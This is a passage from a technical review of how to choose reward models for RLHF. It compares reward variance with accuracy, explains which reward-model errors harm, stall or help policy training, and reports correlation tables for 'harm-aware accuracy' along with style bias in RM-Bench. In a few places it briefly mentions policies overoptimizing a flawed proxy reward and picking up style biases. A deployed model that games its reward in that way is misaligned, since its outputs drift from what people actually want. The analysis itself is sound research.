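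These numbers make the case against accuracy look stronger than it is. The published rank correlations are based on only six reward models, five trained and one artificial. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five trained models identically, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. The artificial model, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, pulls the correlation for accuracy down. It proves that accuracy isn't sufficient, but developers rarely face a choice involving such a model.

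RM-Bench consists mostly of GPT-4o's answers, so the results for other models' answers are more relevant to it. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization when their accuracy was high on other models' answers but low on the policy's own. Wen and colleagues had found a much smaller difference between the two kinds of accuracy, so the size of this problem probably depends on how the reward models differ.

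High reward variance isn't always good either, because it can come from style. In the small model, style accounts for 93% of model B's reward variance at s = 3, so training on B would push the policy strongly in the wrong direction. Similarly, among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

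Removing a style bonus should also lower reward variance, as it does for model B at s = 1, where the variance falls from 3.75 to 1.5. A debiased reward model may therefore need more training steps to produce the same gain, and a comparison after a fixed number of steps could make it look worse than it is. This is an inference from the small model. Methods such as GRPO partly avoid the problem by rescaling the scores for each prompt.

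Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues proved this and observed it with Pythia and Llama policies. This dependence might help explain why mismatched reward models did badly in the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, but this is a guess.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

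Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examined which of a reward model's mistakes affect training. In the simplest version of their analysis, each answer y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and the policy converts the logits into probabilities. Training changes the logit of y at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. The difference r(y) − V is the answer's advantage. An answer therefore gains quickly only if it scores above average and the policy already writes it fairly often.

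One of their simulations has five possible answers. The table adds each answer's initial rate of change, first with the true reward and then with a faulty reward that gives the mediocre answer −1.

| Answer | Initial probability | True reward | Rate with the true reward | Rate with the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
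| Each of three bad answers | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the policy's average reward starts at zero. The best answer has a larger advantage than the mediocre one (1 compared with 0.8), but the mediocre answer is ten times as likely, so its logit grows eight times as fast. The probability of the best answer falls at first. As the policy shifts toward the mediocre answer, the average reward approaches 0.8. Almost no answer then has both a high probability and a large advantage, so training stalls.

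With the faulty reward, the average is −0.9 and the mediocre answer's reward is slightly below it, so the mediocre answer becomes less likely and the policy moves directly toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The initial reward variance is 0.82 with the true reward and 0.19 with the faulty one, so high initial variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

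The same reasoning leads to a classification of errors:

| Error by the reward model | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful | The policy may learn to write it |
| A common bad answer scores above average but below the best one | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually benign | The answer doesn't gain probability |
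| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign | Its low probability makes its effect tiny |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Can be beneficial | The policy can move past it to a better one |

Shang and colleagues also observed stalling in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting an answer with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for meeting either one could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only fully correct answers led it to learn both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding reward for mediocre answers can help, but it is risky if good answers are rare.

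### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the classification to design a new measure, harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a ranking error if the wrong answer scores below the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to the correct answer and 2.3 to the wrong one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy counts it if the policy's answers average 1.0, but not if they average 3.0. Another version gives more weight to pairs whose answers the policy is more likely to write.

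To test the measure, they trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts and repeating each run three times. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. The Spearman correlations below are between each measure and the policy's gain in true reward. They are new calculations from the published tables.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Ordinary accuracy, RewardBench 2 prompts |
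|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy did better than ordinary accuracy for both Llama policies but made little difference for the other two. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so none of the correlations on training prompts is distinguishable from zero. The theory may be right about which errors matter, but the measure based on it is not yet reliable enough for choosing a reward model.

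Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts was a worse predictor for every policy. For OLMo, the two reward models with the lowest accuracy on those prompts produced the two best policies. Any fixed benchmark may have this problem, including RM-Bench, whose prompts also differ from those a developer trains on.

The same reward model can help one policy and harm another, even though its accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't change. InternLM2-1.8B was right on 82.8% of the training-prompt pairs. It gave OLMo the largest gain of any of the 13 reward models, but caused the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy to collapse. A judge model preferred the trained Llama policy's answer to the starting policy's less than 1% of the time.

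The standard Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has a hard accuracy of 86.5 on RM-Bench, but it ranked between 10th and 12th of the 13 reward models for all four policies. These low ranks may not count against hard accuracy, because ArmoRM, which served as the true reward, may itself favor style. *reward-lens* (2026) found that ArmoRM gave higher scores to formatted answers, although the test had only two pairs. If the true reward favors formatting, a reward model that resists it will seem to train worse policies.

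The choice of true reward matters. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment for the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy with that Skywork model as the true reward and ArmoRM as one of the 13 reward models. The correlation for ordinary accuracy was 0.76 instead of −0.11. Five of the 13 belong to the same Skywork family as the new true reward, which inflates the figure, but the correlation is still 0.51 among the other eight.

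### Style-controlled pairs that the policy would never write

Neither of these theoretical papers tests RM-Bench, so applying their results to style-controlled pairs is an inference. In RM-Bench's chat domain, many hard comparisons pair a correct answer of about 40 tokens with a wrong one of nearly 500. If a policy always writes long answers in Markdown, a reward model that scores the 40-token answers too low may do no harm. Comparisons in which both answers are detailed and use Markdown would then be a better guide to the policy's quality, and RM-Bench counts those toward normal accuracy.

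Some other hard comparisons may also matter little for this policy. A style-biased reward model gives the policy's long, formatted answers high scores, so their average score is high. A wrong answer in plain text could score higher than a shorter correct one but still fall below that average, so training would not favor it. The same ranking error would be more likely to matter for a policy that mixes short and long answers.

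This argument has weaknesses. When Shang and colleagues weighted pairs by how likely the policy was to write the answers, their measure did not consistently predict better. Their proof that errors on rare answers are negligible requires those answers to be extremely rare at the start, and the maximum starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training. PPO may also make an initially rare answer style common.

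In the fuller version of their analysis, an answer can also gain probability because similar answers score above average. A policy that gets higher scores for slightly longer answers could therefore become more likely to write much longer ones, even if it had never written any. A reward model's mistake on a pair that the policy would never write can still be a useful warning, because the same style bonus probably affects the answers the policy does write.
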